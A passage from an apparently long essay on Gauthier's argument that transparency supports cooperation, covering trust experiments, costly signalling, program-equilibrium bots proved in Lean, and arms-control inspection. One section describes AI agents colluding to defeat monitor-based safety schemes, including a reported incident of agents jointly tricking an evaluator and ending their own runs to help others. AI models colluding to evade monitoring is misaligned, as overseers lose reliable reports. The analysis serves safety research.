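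These conversions assume that the odds ratio stays the same when people become more suspicious, and that people act on their predictions. They also apply an average from experiments with different payoffs to a single game. Another problem is that players predicted acts, while Gauthier's argument is about dispositions. If Rose is a conditional cooperator who wrongly takes Bill for a defector, she will defect on him. She then counts as a defector in the experiment, and if Bill correctly saw her as a conditional cooperator, his prediction counts as a mistake.

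These figures might therefore understate how well people read dispositions. People may also know when to rely on their judgement, since Sparks and colleagues found some evidence that players were more confident in their correct predictions. Someone free to choose her partners could deal only with those she felt sure about. Players in the experiments could not refuse a game, so the results don't show how much this would help.

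People are translucent in Gauthier's sense, at least when they discuss the game beforehand, but a brief conversation doesn't make strangers translucent enough for his argument to hold with these payoffs. A defender could reasonably reply that we rarely trust someone with anything important after half an hour, and that most cooperation is between people who know each other much better.

### Paying to check on a partner

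Unlike these experiments, *Trust, but verify?* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2014) charged players for looking, in a trust game with 152 students at Heidelberg. Each pair played twelve rounds. If the first mover refused to trust, both got 15 tokens. If she trusted and the second mover honoured her trust, she got 30 and he got 25. If he cheated, she got 5 and he got 50.

The researchers varied how she learned what he had done. In one condition she found out automatically. In another she had to ask, but asking was free. In the third, asking cost 5 tokens, a third of what she gained from a round in which he honoured her trust. If she didn't ask, she found out only after the experiment ended. He never learned whether she had checked.

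| | Automatic | Free check | Check costs 5 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 36 | 56 | 60 |
| Share of rounds in which first movers trusted | 63.9% | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| Share of trusting moves they checked | All, automatically | 100% | 46.9% |
| Joint payoff per round, after checking costs | 46.0 | 47.3 | 46.0 |

Trust did not fall when checking carried a fee, although Goeschl and Jarke had expected it to. They reasoned that paying the fee would use up part of the gain from trust, and that anyone who saved it could be cheated repeatedly without knowing. The three rates of trust don't differ significantly, and the highest was in the condition with the fee. The experiment gives no sign of a collapse in trust, but with only 18 pairs in the automatic condition and 30 in the condition with the fee, it could have missed a modest difference.

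First movers who had to pay to check on their partners did so mostly in the early rounds. After the fifth round, they left most of their trusting moves unchecked. They checked less only if they had seen their partner behave well early on. Lukyanov's inspector follows a similar pattern.

The early checks also have a simpler explanation. In the models of Frank and of Güth, Kliemt and Peleg, Rose looks before she decides whether to trust. These students looked afterwards, so a check couldn't save them from being cheated in that round and could only help them decide what to do in later ones. Discovering a cheat in the first round could save 10 tokens in each of eleven more rounds, while discovering one in the last round could save nothing. People would therefore have a reason to check early even if their confidence in their partner never changed.

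When checking cost something, second movers expected it to become less common over time, and those who cheated thought it less likely that their partner was checking than those who didn't cheat did. In the last six rounds, first movers received 39% of the joint payoff when checking cost 5 tokens, compared with about 45% in each of the other conditions. In the second-to-last round, their share fell to 27%.

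First movers did not foresee this. Their stated confidence in their partners was about the same in all three conditions. Goeschl and Jarke suggest that first movers thought of partners as fixed types, and took good behaviour in the first few rounds as evidence of good character. Some second movers may have behaved well at first so that first movers would later trust them without checking. If so, early checking rewarded defectors for posing as cooperators while being watched.

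Together with the unequal payoffs, this fits the prediction that costlier scrutiny leads to more cheating. It doesn't test Güth, Kliemt and Peleg's more surprising prediction that the share of people who look stays the same as the cost rises, because their model concerns strangers who meet once and the experiment tried only one price above zero. Goeschl and Jarke point out that checking could become expensive enough to destroy trust, and that their experiment can't show at what price this would happen.

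### Paying to be recognised

Cooperators can also try to make themselves easier to find. Lang, Chvaja and colleagues (2022), in *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action*, tested whether a wasteful payment would bring cooperators together. They were interested in painful or expensive rituals, which some researchers think show commitment to a group. They fixed their predictions and methods before collecting the data.

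The 372 Czech students first played a public goods game. Each of four players decides how much money to put into a common pool, the experimenter doubles the pool, and the players share it equally. Each crown contributed returns half a crown to each of the four players, so contributing makes the group richer but the contributor poorer. Students stated how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three. From their answers, the researchers classed 171 as cooperators, 94 as selfish and 107 as "tempted", meaning that they cooperated only when the gain from free-riding was low.

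The students then chose between two kinds of group for five more rounds, with 40 crowns each per round. In one kind, every member would destroy part of that money before each round to show their intentions. The sacrifice was 15% for some students and 2.5% for others. In the other kind, members sacrificed nothing. The instructions for both kinds said that members should contribute as much as possible.

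| Type of student | Chance of joining when the sacrifice is 15% | Chance of joining when it is 2.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperators | 57% | 67% |
| Tempted | 46% | 70% |
| Selfish | 32% | 61% |

Lang and colleagues made four main predictions:

- **The larger sacrifice would separate cooperators from selfish students more sharply.** The estimates point this way, but the difference between the two sacrifices is uncertain enough that it could be zero.
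- **Selfish students would be more likely to call the larger sacrifice too expensive.** They were. When they explained their choice of group, 30% of them mentioned waste, compared with 14% of cooperators. The smaller sacrifice produced no such gap.
- **Students who made the larger sacrifice would contribute more of what they had left.** They did. They gave nothing only 6% of the time, compared with 25% in the matching groups without a sacrifice. With the smaller sacrifice, the figures were 8% and 16%.
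- **Students who made the larger sacrifice would also earn more.** They didn't. They earned about the same as students in the matching groups without one, and the highest earnings went to those who made the smaller sacrifice.

The fourth prediction failed because a group that destroys 15% of its money has to contribute much more of the rest to catch up. If members of an ordinary group contribute 45% of their money, members of the group with the larger sacrifice must contribute about 71% of what remains to earn the same, while members of the group with the smaller sacrifice must contribute 49%.

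The larger sacrifice also sorted people imperfectly. If we apply each type's chance of joining to the whole pool of students, selfish students are 25% of the pool and about 17% of the groups that made the larger sacrifice, while cooperators are 46% of the pool and about 55% of those groups. The sacrifice deterred many cooperators too. The smaller sacrifice hardly sorted people, leaving groups with about 23% selfish students and 46% cooperators.

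This makes sorting a doubtful explanation for the high earnings in the groups that made the smaller sacrifice. Lang and colleagues think the smaller sacrifice sorted people well enough to help. It seems at least as likely that members contributed more because they expected the others who had joined to do the same. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because students chose their own groups and everyone knew what the sacrifice was meant to show.

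Unlike a concealment cost, which only mimics pay, the sacrifice was the same for everyone in the group. A selfish student would stay out only if he expected to gain less from joining than a cooperator did, or minded the waste more. But he could easily expect to gain. Suppose the other three contribute 70% of their remaining money in a group with the larger sacrifice and 45% in an ordinary group. A free-rider would get about 70 crowns a round in the first and 67 in the second, so he would do better to pay the 6 crowns and join. His advantage would shrink if the others saw the low total and cut their own contributions.

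### What a short game can't show about a long race

These experiments measure how well people read each other at one moment, while Gauthier's argument is about what happens as everyone gets better at it. Modest accuracy, such as an odds ratio of 2.19, could mean that people have never needed to be good at detection, or that detection and concealment have both improved a great deal and kept pace with each other. Myagkov and Orbell describe the second possibility as a standoff, in which each side has to keep investing just to stay where it is.

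Defectors in a one-shot game also have little chance to practise. They meet a few strangers and play for a few dollars. A professional swindler can try a trick on hundreds of people and keep the versions that work. Cooperators can learn too, for example by hearing how a friend was cheated. To study how defectors and cooperators adapt to each other, experimenters would have to let the same people meet new partners many times, tell them how each deal turned out, and let both sides pay for training.

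Players may not treat these games as one-shot. Students at the same university may meet again, and Sparks and colleagues doubt that a promise of anonymity stops them from thinking about that after a face-to-face conversation. Some of the cooperation that players predicted may therefore have come from concern for reputation, which people inclined to defect can also feel.

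## From 2004: Programs that read one another, and how much they must see

Strangers in a laboratory read each other only a little better than chance. Computer programs can do far better, because one program can take another's complete text as input before it acts. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, observes that programs can be fully transparent to one another in a way that people cannot. Theorists can therefore use programs to study the extreme case in Gauthier's argument directly, although full transparency is hard even to define.

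### A list of strategies that is never complete

Gauthier gives transparent people a choice of two dispositions, conditional cooperation and defection. Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, considers the dispositions Gauthier leaves out. If everyone else is either a conditional cooperator or a defector, a player can cooperate with conditional cooperators only, with defectors only, with both or with neither. Gauthier omits the second and third of these types. Once they are included, everybody needs a rule for dealing with four types, and there are sixteen such rules. If each of those rules defines a type, there are 65,536 possible rules for dealing with the sixteen types, and the number keeps growing without end.

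Making the list infinite doesn't help, as Wärneryd shows with a method Georg Cantor devised for comparing infinite sets. If every strategy on a list has a fixed response to every strategy, including itself, we can define a new strategy that defects against each listed strategy that cooperates with its own copies and cooperates with each one that defects against its own copies. The new strategy differs from every strategy on the list in at least one response, so it can't be on the list.

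Players therefore cannot see each other's strategies perfectly and also be free to respond in every possible way. In an equilibrium, neither player would do better with another *available* strategy, and here no definite set of strategies is available. Wärneryd therefore calls it misleading to argue that a conditional cooperator is safe whatever strategies are on the list because she defects against every other strategy. In *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection*, he had already called complete transparency logically inconsistent.

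This objection concerns how theorists describe the game and doesn't show that cooperation would fail. A consistent description has to limit either what players see or how they can respond. Wärneryd limits what they see. Suppose each player learns only which of two classes the other's strategy belongs to. A strategy is then a pair of actions, one for each class, so there are four strategies. In one of his examples, which has the payoffs of the cap swap, class 1 contains the strategies that cooperate with class 1.

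| Strategy | Against class 1 | Against class 2 | Own class | Payoff against a conditional cooperator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconditional cooperator | Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| Conditional cooperator | Cooperate | Defect | 1 | 2 |
| Contrarian | Defect | Cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Defector | Defect | Defect | 2 | 1 |

Two conditional cooperators are in equilibrium, because no strategy earns more than 2 against either of them. This holds even though neither can tell whether the other is a conditional or an unconditional cooperator, so Wärneryd concludes that players need to know only how the other plans to treat a cooperator. His example also avoids Holly Smith's objection that nobody can look for conditional cooperators without already knowing what they are. The classes are just labels, and a strategy belongs to class 1 if it cooperates against that label.

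But seeing the other player's class allows many outcomes besides cooperation. Wärneryd proves that, with suitable classes, the players can come as close as they like to any pair of average payoffs the game allows, as long as each gets more than they could guarantee for themselves (a payoff of 1 in the cap swap). He also doubts that people carry marks that reliably reveal even a class, since defectors would gain by copying them.

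### Programs as strategies

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz limited the responses instead. In the games he described in 2004, each player submits a program, which reads the text of the other player's program and then acts. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. According to Wärneryd, economists had studied similar games since the 1980s. He explains that his objection does not apply to any of these games because they allow only strategies that someone can write as a program.

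Cantor's troublesome strategy, for example, does to each program the opposite of what that program does to its own copies. To work this out, it runs the other program on that program's own text and reverses the result. When it meets a copy of itself, it has to run itself on its own text, which starts the same process again, so it never finishes. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, rule out such cases by admitting only sets in which every program finishes against every member of the set.

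Tennenholtz's example was a program, now known as CliqueBot, that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Rose and Bill both submit CliqueBot, they swap caps and each gets 2. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's program defects and he gets at most 1. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing alone.

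A program can't copy CliqueBot's text exactly and then defect, because a program with that text is CliqueBot and cooperates with its copies. By contrast, a cheat can have a green beard or buy an honest trader's reviews. Bill also can't change his mind once Rose's cap arrives, because he has already left the decision to his program. Both advantages depend on Bill actually running the text that Rose's program reads.

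CliqueBot's weakness is that it defects against nearly every other program. If Bill's programmer adds a blank line, Bill's program and Rose's defect against each other, even though the difference is trivial. To cooperate, the players would have to agree on every character beforehand.

### Cooperating only on proof

A better program would work out what the other is going to do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied one such program, which they named DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation") and other researchers call FairBot. It searches all proofs of up to k symbols for one showing that the other program cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

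DupocBot cooperates only after proving that the other program does too. If k is large enough, it finds a proof for a program that always cooperates. It can't find one for a program that always defects, because a sound proof system proves only true statements. For the same reason, no program can exploit DupocBot.

Critch and colleagues showed that, for large enough k, two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. They relied on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if a proof system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can also prove X.

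Let X be the statement that the two copies cooperate. If X has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate, which makes X true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove X.

Löb's argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if L has a proof, then X is true". The argument runs as follows, ignoring proof length.

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one.
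2. L together with the fact that L has a proof gives X. So X has a proof as well.
3. If X has a proof, the copies find it and cooperate, so X is true.
4. We have shown that if L has a proof, X is true. But that is L itself, so L now has a proof.
5. By step 2, X has a proof too, and the copies find it.

We never have to follow one copy reasoning about the other's reasoning about the first, so there is no infinite regress. The proofs also have to fit within k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show that they do when k is large, because the argument only needs to check proofs far shorter than k. They confirmed the whole result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

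DupocBot also cooperates with programs that look nothing like it, such as CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's. Such programs partly solve the problem Mintoff described, in which two constrained maximizers who know each other's dispositions might both post their caps or both wait. If Rose and Bill each send a DupocBot with a large enough k, both post.

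The result depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other program defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more trusting, because Löb's theorem now lets each prove that the other defects. If CupodBot meets DupocBot, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. Duclaux and colleagues proved this by swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere, which turns each program into the other and every proof into another of equal length. The two programs must therefore act in opposite ways, and DupocBot must be the one that defects because no program can exploit it.

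Even a program that reads another's whole text may fail to predict what the other will do. Suppose a program cooperates only because its own proof search has failed. To cooperate with it, DupocBot has to prove that the search fails, and that proof may be too long for DupocBot to find. Duclaux and colleagues show that some outcomes depend on an open question about the length of such proofs. Their main results assume that the proofs are too long, and they then repeat the analysis under the opposite assumption.

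### People who think their plans may show

People see far less of each other than this, and theorists have modelled partial transparency in both people and programs. Capraro and Halpern's translucent players avoid Wärneryd's problem because they choose only between ordinary actions. A player cooperates if α × β × benefit exceeds the cost, where α is his estimate of the chance that his partner would notice a switch to defection, and β is the chance that she would otherwise cooperate.

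Capraro and Halpern use this to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, where partners sit at computers and can't see any sign of a change of plan. They suggest that players bring their beliefs from everyday life, where such changes often do show. They list six regularities, across four games, that a good explanation should account for. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two people claim compensation for identical lost luggage. If their claims differ, both get the lower amount, but the person who claimed less also gets a bonus and the other pays an equal penalty. In Bertrand competition, several firms set prices and the firm with the lowest price makes all the sales.

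| Game | Cooperation rises with | Cooperation falls with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | The benefit of cooperating | The cost of cooperating |
| Public goods game | The return on contributions; the number of players | |
| Traveler's Dilemma | | The size of the bonus and penalty |
| Bertrand competition | | The number of firms; the lowest price allowed |

The model explains why larger groups cooperate more in public goods games but less in Bertrand competition. In a public goods game where each dollar contributed returns half a dollar to every player, contributing is worthwhile if α × β exceeds 1/(N − 1), where N is the number of players. With four players, α × β must exceed 1/3, but with ten it must exceed only 1/9, because more people might notice a change of plan and withhold their own money. In Bertrand competition, each additional firm might undercut the others. If prices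 can range from 2 to 100 and β is 1/2, cooperating is irrational with seven or more firms, however visible each firm thinks it is.

These successes are weaker evidence than they look, because the predictions concern only the direction of each effect. To derive them, Capraro and Halpern also assume that the population includes people with every combination of α and β. An older model by Charness and Rabin, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, also predicts all six regularities. Capraro and Halpern think several causes are probably at work. They make two predictions that they believe nobody has tested. Cooperation should increase in the Traveler's Dilemma when the range of possible claims widens, and in Bertrand competition when the highest allowed price rises.

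They also recommend measuring α, which would be a more direct test. They mention experiments in which pictures of watching eyes made people give more and litter less, and suggest that the eyes made people feel more transparent. Until somebody measures α, we can't rule out that mistaken beliefs about transparency explain much of the cooperation. These beliefs may also last, since a person who never switches to defection never finds out whether anyone would have noticed.

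### Programs with a blurred view of each other

Duclaux and colleagues let programs see each other partially. Each program receives a *belief* about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. The belief is a set of probabilities, for example 70% that the opponent is DupocBot and 10% that it always defects. It depends on the opponent's actual program, but may also assign some probability to other programs.

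They first prove when such information is useless. Suppose each player can always replace a program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whichever action the player prefers. Then the only stable outcomes in which each player settles on a single program are those of the ordinary game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. This is the case of a mimic whose disguise is free and never fails. Testing a program has the same weakness if the program can tell a test from a real deal, because its owner can make it behave well in every test and cheat in real deals.

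One pair of their programs shows how a test can mislead. TitForTatBot simulates how its opponent would treat an unconditional cooperator, and does the same. OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate even with a permanent defector. OBot would therefore cooperate with the unconditional cooperator, so TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot. But OBot defects, because TitForTatBot would not cooperate with a permanent defector.

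Duclaux and colleagues set T at 3, R at 2, P at 0 and S at −1 in their experiments. The payoffs for mutual defection and for being exploited are each 1 lower than in the cap swap, which lowers the detection benchmark from 1/2 to 1/3. Players choose from eight programs, including the two above, DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect.

For the case of full transparency, the researchers drew 1,000 random starting mixtures of programs and let those that earned more become more common. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. DupocBot would have started below 1% in about 70 of them, judging by how the researchers drew the mixtures. This fits Gauthier's formula, in which cooperators can spread from any starting share if defectors never exploit them. When the researchers added one program that cooperates with everyone except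 DupocBot and another that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, the share of populations reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5%.

Under partial transparency, a program determines which of its possible opponents it would cooperate with. It adds up the probabilities of facing each of them, and cooperates if the total reaches its *caution level*. At a caution level of 0.8, it cooperates only if there is at least an 80% chance that its opponent is one of them.

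The researchers blurred the beliefs in two ways. Programs are easy to confuse in the *behavioural* version if they act alike against the same opponents, and in the *syntactic* version if their code has a similar structure. To put both on one scale, the researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Eight equally likely programs leave 3 bits of uncertainty, so a transparency of 0.5 means that the signal removes 1.5 bits on average.

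They then varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At every step they computed the equilibria and simulated how random populations evolve. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Behavioural version | Syntactic version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
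| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. In the behavioural version with a caution level of 0.8, defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always ended in defection, except in three narrow ranges in the behavioural version, where four programs kept replacing one another and both sides cooperated about a fifth of the time.

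The change is abrupt because the same two programs always produce the same result in these simulations. A slightly sharper belief makes no difference until it pushes some program's total past its caution level. By contrast, a person who reads others imperfectly makes random mistakes, so better detection gradually changes how often a defector gets away with it.

More cautious programs need more transparency because, when transparency is partial, a program facing a good partner still assigns some probability to the partner being bad. At a caution level of 1, any such probability prevents cooperation. In these experiments, every belief gives each of the eight programs some probability until transparency is complete, so programs at this level need full transparency by construction.

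A more serious limitation is that the thresholds show how much transparency is enough only for programs that add up probabilities. Cleverer programs could manage with much less. Once transparency is above zero, each of the eight programs produces a different belief in its opponent, so a program could in principle learn to recognise the belief that its own copy produces, cooperate when it receives exactly that belief, and defect otherwise. Two such programs would be in equilibrium at any transparency above zero, for the same reason as two CliqueBots.

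The thresholds also depend on the assumption about long proofs. When Duclaux and colleagues reversed that assumption, full cooperation still emerged at high transparency. But at the higher caution levels, it also appeared over some ranges of low transparency, then disappeared and returned as transparency increased. They don't claim a single threshold in that case, and they leave open whether more transparency always preserves the outcomes that less transparency allowed.

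### When cooperation is collusion

Gauthier wanted people to cooperate, but Duclaux and colleagues worry about AI agents that cooperate at other people's expense. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe have one agent criticise or monitor another, and these methods fail if the agents cover for each other. The agents are in a Prisoner's Dilemma when each would gain by reporting the other but both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting. In that case, the designer wants to prevent the cooperative outcome, which is mutual silence.

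The designer may therefore want the agents to know *less* about each other. Duclaux and colleagues treat what each program can observe as the designer's choice, and argue that this choice matters for such safety methods. In their model, keeping transparency below the threshold usually prevents collusion. Relying on this would be risky, because the agents might use weak clues better than these eight programs do. Knowing that the other agent is a copy of the same model could be such a clue.

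Duclaux and colleagues also cite reports on a 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for others, apparently against their individual interests. The reports show why collusion is a practical concern, but the incident doesn't test the model, in which simple programs play a single game. They expect transparency to have the same effect in large language models, but acknowledge that those differ greatly from their eight programs.

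### The price of reading a program

In all these experiments, reading another program did not lower a program's payoff. In 962 of the 1,000 fully transparent populations, unconditional cooperators survived alongside DupocBot and earned the same payoff. If reading did lower payoffs, the unconditional cooperators would free-ride on DupocBot, as their human counterparts do on people who pay to look.

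Duclaux and colleagues describe their programs' proof searches as finite but impractical, so they worked out the results mathematically instead of running the programs. For twelve short programs, which form 78 pairs, this part of the work took about 20,000 lines of Lean, mostly written by AI agents. It settled 69 pairs, and the other nine depend on the open question about long proofs.

Running the other program may take less computation. Two programs that both try this can go on forever, each simulating the other simulating itself, but this doesn't happen when only one side simulates. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which players can simulate others at a cost. In the trust game, if Rose can simulate Bill's program at a cost of 0.1 before she decides whether to trust it, then in equilibrium he submits an honest program 90% of the time and she simulates it half the time.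 These are the same figures as in Güth, Kliemt and Peleg's mixture of people who look and people who don't.

The result of checking one program applies to every identical copy in the same situation, whereas Rose learns nothing about Bill's neighbour by checking Bill. A thousand customers of the same trading program could therefore share the cost of a single inspection. But the owner would also reveal the rest of the program's text to the inspectors, including any business secrets.

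When the same agents deal with each other repeatedly, they can check what a partner has done instead of reading its program. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies agents who give up some payoff each time they check whether a partner's action was cooperative. Tit-for-Tat, which copies the partner's last move, has to check in every round. A trusting strategy starts as Tit-for-Tat, but checks only occasionally once the partner has cooperated often enough. If it catches the partner defecting, it goes back to Tit-for-Tat. A third strategy exploits this trust by cooperating until it has earned it and then always defecting.

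Their payoffs can be those of the cap swap minus 1, so mutual cooperation is worth 1 and exploiting a cooperator is worth 2. Suppose a relationship lasts 50 rounds, each check lowers the checker's payoff by 0.25, and trust begins after five rounds. Two Tit-for-Tat players then average 0.75 each per round. The table applies Perret and colleagues' formulas to the other strategies.

| Chance of a check after trust begins | Two trusting players, each | An exploiter against a trusting player |
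| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.97 | 1.27 |
| 4% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.47 |

A trusting player who checks one round in ten avoids most of the cost of checking and still catches an exploiter after about ten rounds of cheating, but one who checks one round in fifty leaves exploiters better off than honest partners. Perret and colleagues found in simulations that trusting strategies can outcompete Tit-for-Tat in many kinds of dilemma when checking is costly. Their presence also increased cooperation, even with exploiters in the population. Trusting strategies helped most where the temptation to defect was strong, and also helped where agents sometimes defected by mistake.

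This largely repeats the finding from Lukyanov's model and Goeschl and Jarke's experiment that people check early and then less often. The new point is that occasional checks can keep exploiters from doing better than honest partners, provided the checks never stop. The students in Heidelberg played only twelve rounds, so an exploiter who waited until late in the game had little to lose if caught.

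Perret and colleagues note that verifying an AI agent's actions might involve simulating its code, which would take resources that depend on the simulating agent's power and the auditing arrangements in place. The two sides of a deal could need very different amounts. A powerful agent could easily read a simple one while being too complicated for the simple one to read. Gauthier's argument, however, assumes that both sides get better at detection at about the same rate.

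## From 2020: When being seen costs cooperators and defectors differently

A defector who opens up to inspection risks losing partners and his reputation, while an honest person risks exposing her private life, business secrets and weaknesses. A visit to Rose's house would show that she owns a red cap, but also that her back door doesn't lock. Her letters might show how much she wants a blue cap. With the usual payoffs, she would pay up to 1 on top of her own cap to get it. If Bill knows this, he can demand an extra 0.9, which leaves her with 1.1 instead of 2.

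### Why silence can give people away

An older result in economics suggests that honest people will reveal themselves anyway. Suppose five people are selling used bicycles worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each can prove what his bicycle is worth. If nobody does, buyers will pay the average, 3. The owner of the best bicycle can get 5 by proving its worth, so he does. Buyers then expect a silent seller's bicycle to be worth 2.5, so the owner of the next best proves its worth too. This continues until only the owner of the worst bicycle has nothing to gain by proving its worth, and buyers can infer it from his silence.

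Economists call this *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each proved it in 1981, and teaching slides from Duke University (2025) list among its assumptions that buyers know the seller has the information and that disclosing it is free. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* adds that the law against fraud must be strong enough to keep sellers truthful. Sellers of good products can then make claims that sellers of bad ones can't truthfully make.

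If the same argument applied to dispositions, it would lead to full transparency much faster than Gauthier's gradual improvement in detection. Conditional cooperators would open their records, and everyone would know that those who didn't were defectors, so Rose wouldn't need any skill at reading people.

But unravelling stops early if disclosure costs money. If proving a bicycle's quality costs 0.6, the owners of the two worst stay silent and get 1.5 each, because the owner of the better one would net only 1.4 by proving its quality. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) mentions that unravelling can also fail because others might not know whether a silent person has any proof to offer. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses people who stay silent because they don't know what their audience wants to hear.

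### What openness has to be worth

In the cap swap, suppose that people treat anyone who stays closed as a defector. A conditional cooperator who opens up to another gets R − e_C, and one who stays closed gets P. She therefore opens up only if

e_C < R − P,

which means an exposure cost below 1 in the running example. If she has to open up before she knows whom she is facing, the limit is lower. With a share x of cooperators in the population, she gains R − P only that often, so e_C has to be below x(R − P). When half the population are cooperators, an exposure cost of 0.5 is enough to keep her closed.

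Exposure costs also differ between honest people, so staying closed is weaker evidence of cheating. Suppose that 90% of the people in Bill's position in the trust game are trustworthy. One in five of them values his secrets at more than 1 and stays closed, while the others open up at a small cost. Honest people who stay closed then make up 18% of the population and cheats 10%, so a closed stranger is honest 64% of the time, and Rose does better to trust him than to refuse. But once she trusts closed strangers, the other honest people have no reason to open up, so they close too. Rose then can't tell who the cheats are, and they earn 3 while honest people earn 2.

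### The gap between what honest people and mimics pay

So far a defector could only stay closed or give himself away. A mimic opens up and passes the inspection. Without exposure costs, cooperation survives mimics who are never caught if the disguise costs them at least T − R. Now suppose everyone has to pass an inspection before anyone will deal with them. A mimic gets T − k − e_D and a conditional cooperator gets R − e_C, so cooperation holds only if

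(k + e_D) − e_C ≥ T − R.

The left-hand side is the difference between a defector's and a cooperator's cost of passing. This is an illustration calculated from the payoffs of the cap swap, not a published theorem. The table applies it to a disguise that costs 0.9, slightly too little to deter mimics by itself.

| e_C | e_D | Gap | Cooperator gets | Mimic gets | Cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
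| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | Fails |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | Holds |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 | Fails |

Equal exposure costs cancel out, whatever their size, as long as cooperators still find it worthwhile to open up. When defectors have more to lose, inspection deters them even though their disguise never fails. For example, Bill may fool Rose about his intentions while his papers reveal an old fraud to his neighbours. The honest person has more to lose when he runs a business with secrets and the swindler has only a rented room. In the last row, openness is still worthwhile for a cooperator, since 1.2 is more than 1, but mimics do much better.

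More thorough inspection can therefore make things worse. Suppose Rose asks to see Bill's letters as well as his references, which raises the cost of a convincing disguise from 0.9 to 1.3. If this also raises an honest person's exposure cost from 0.2 to 0.8, while a defector's stays at 0.2, the gap falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Gauthier's argument leaves out exposure costs, so it can't account for this effect.

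If inspections sometimes expose mimics, the gap can be smaller. A chance d of exposure adds d(T − P) to the left-hand side. Inspections then need to catch only 5% of mimics in the first row of the table, but 35% in the last row.

### Why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons

States that consider disarming face exposure costs on the largest scale. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why rivals who arm so rarely negotiate the same outcome instead and save the expense. The common explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state that means to comply could let inspectors in and prove it.

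In the model, state B might arm and state A might monitor it. In each round, A either offers a division of what they dispute or takes a costly action, such as going to war or building up its own forces. B decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to try to arm. In a deal, B doesn't arm and A offers it better terms in return.

B must not find it worthwhile to cheat. With some of the symbols changed to avoid a clash with those above, this requires

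δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλH − I.

δ is the weight of the next round relative to the present one, λ is the chance that one attempt to arm succeeds, and I is the cost of the attempt. G is the deal's total saving to both sides, and H is how much better off B would be newly armed than punished. τ is the chance that A detects an unsuccessful attempt. A successful one is obvious to everyone, so λ also appears on the left.

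For example, suppose the dispute is worth 1 per round and 20 over all rounds, so δ is 0.95. Conflict would leave A with 14 and B with 5, but B would get 10 if he had armed first. An attempt to arm costs 0.05 and succeeds one time in ten. G is then 1 and H is 5, and A has to detect at least 39% of unsuccessful attempts. If B were skilled enough to succeed one time in five, A would have to detect at least 93%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum detection rate the *transparency requirement*.

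When spies and satellites are good enough to meet it, the two sides can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise B has to open up, and A may learn things that help her in a war. The deal then also has to satisfy a *security requirement*:

1 + δW + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] − I ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

W is what A would get from conflict with an open B. N is what B would get once armed, and V is what B would get if he shut the inspectors out and then failed to arm. The right-hand side is the total to be divided. If the most A could get by breaking the deal plus the most B could get by breaking it exceeds that total, no division satisfies both. With the numbers above, B's openness can raise what A would get from conflict from 14 to about 14.55 before A would rather attack than keep the deal.

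A deal with inspections is possible only if some level of openness is high enough to meet the transparency requirement and low enough to meet the security requirement. If openness gave A no military advantage, such a level would always exist, however tempting cheating was, because B could make detection as likely as necessary at no risk to himself. Gauthier assumed that openness carries no such risk, and under that assumption his confidence in better detection is justified.

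Unlike the fixed loss e_C in the cap swap, B's loss from exposure here occurs only if A uses what she has learned, and A cannot commit not to use it. Scrutiny costs almost nothing in the model, since Coe and Vaynman judge the cost of inspectors negligible compared with the cost of weapons.

### Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman compare the model with negotiations from three periods, asking what policymakers believed at the time.

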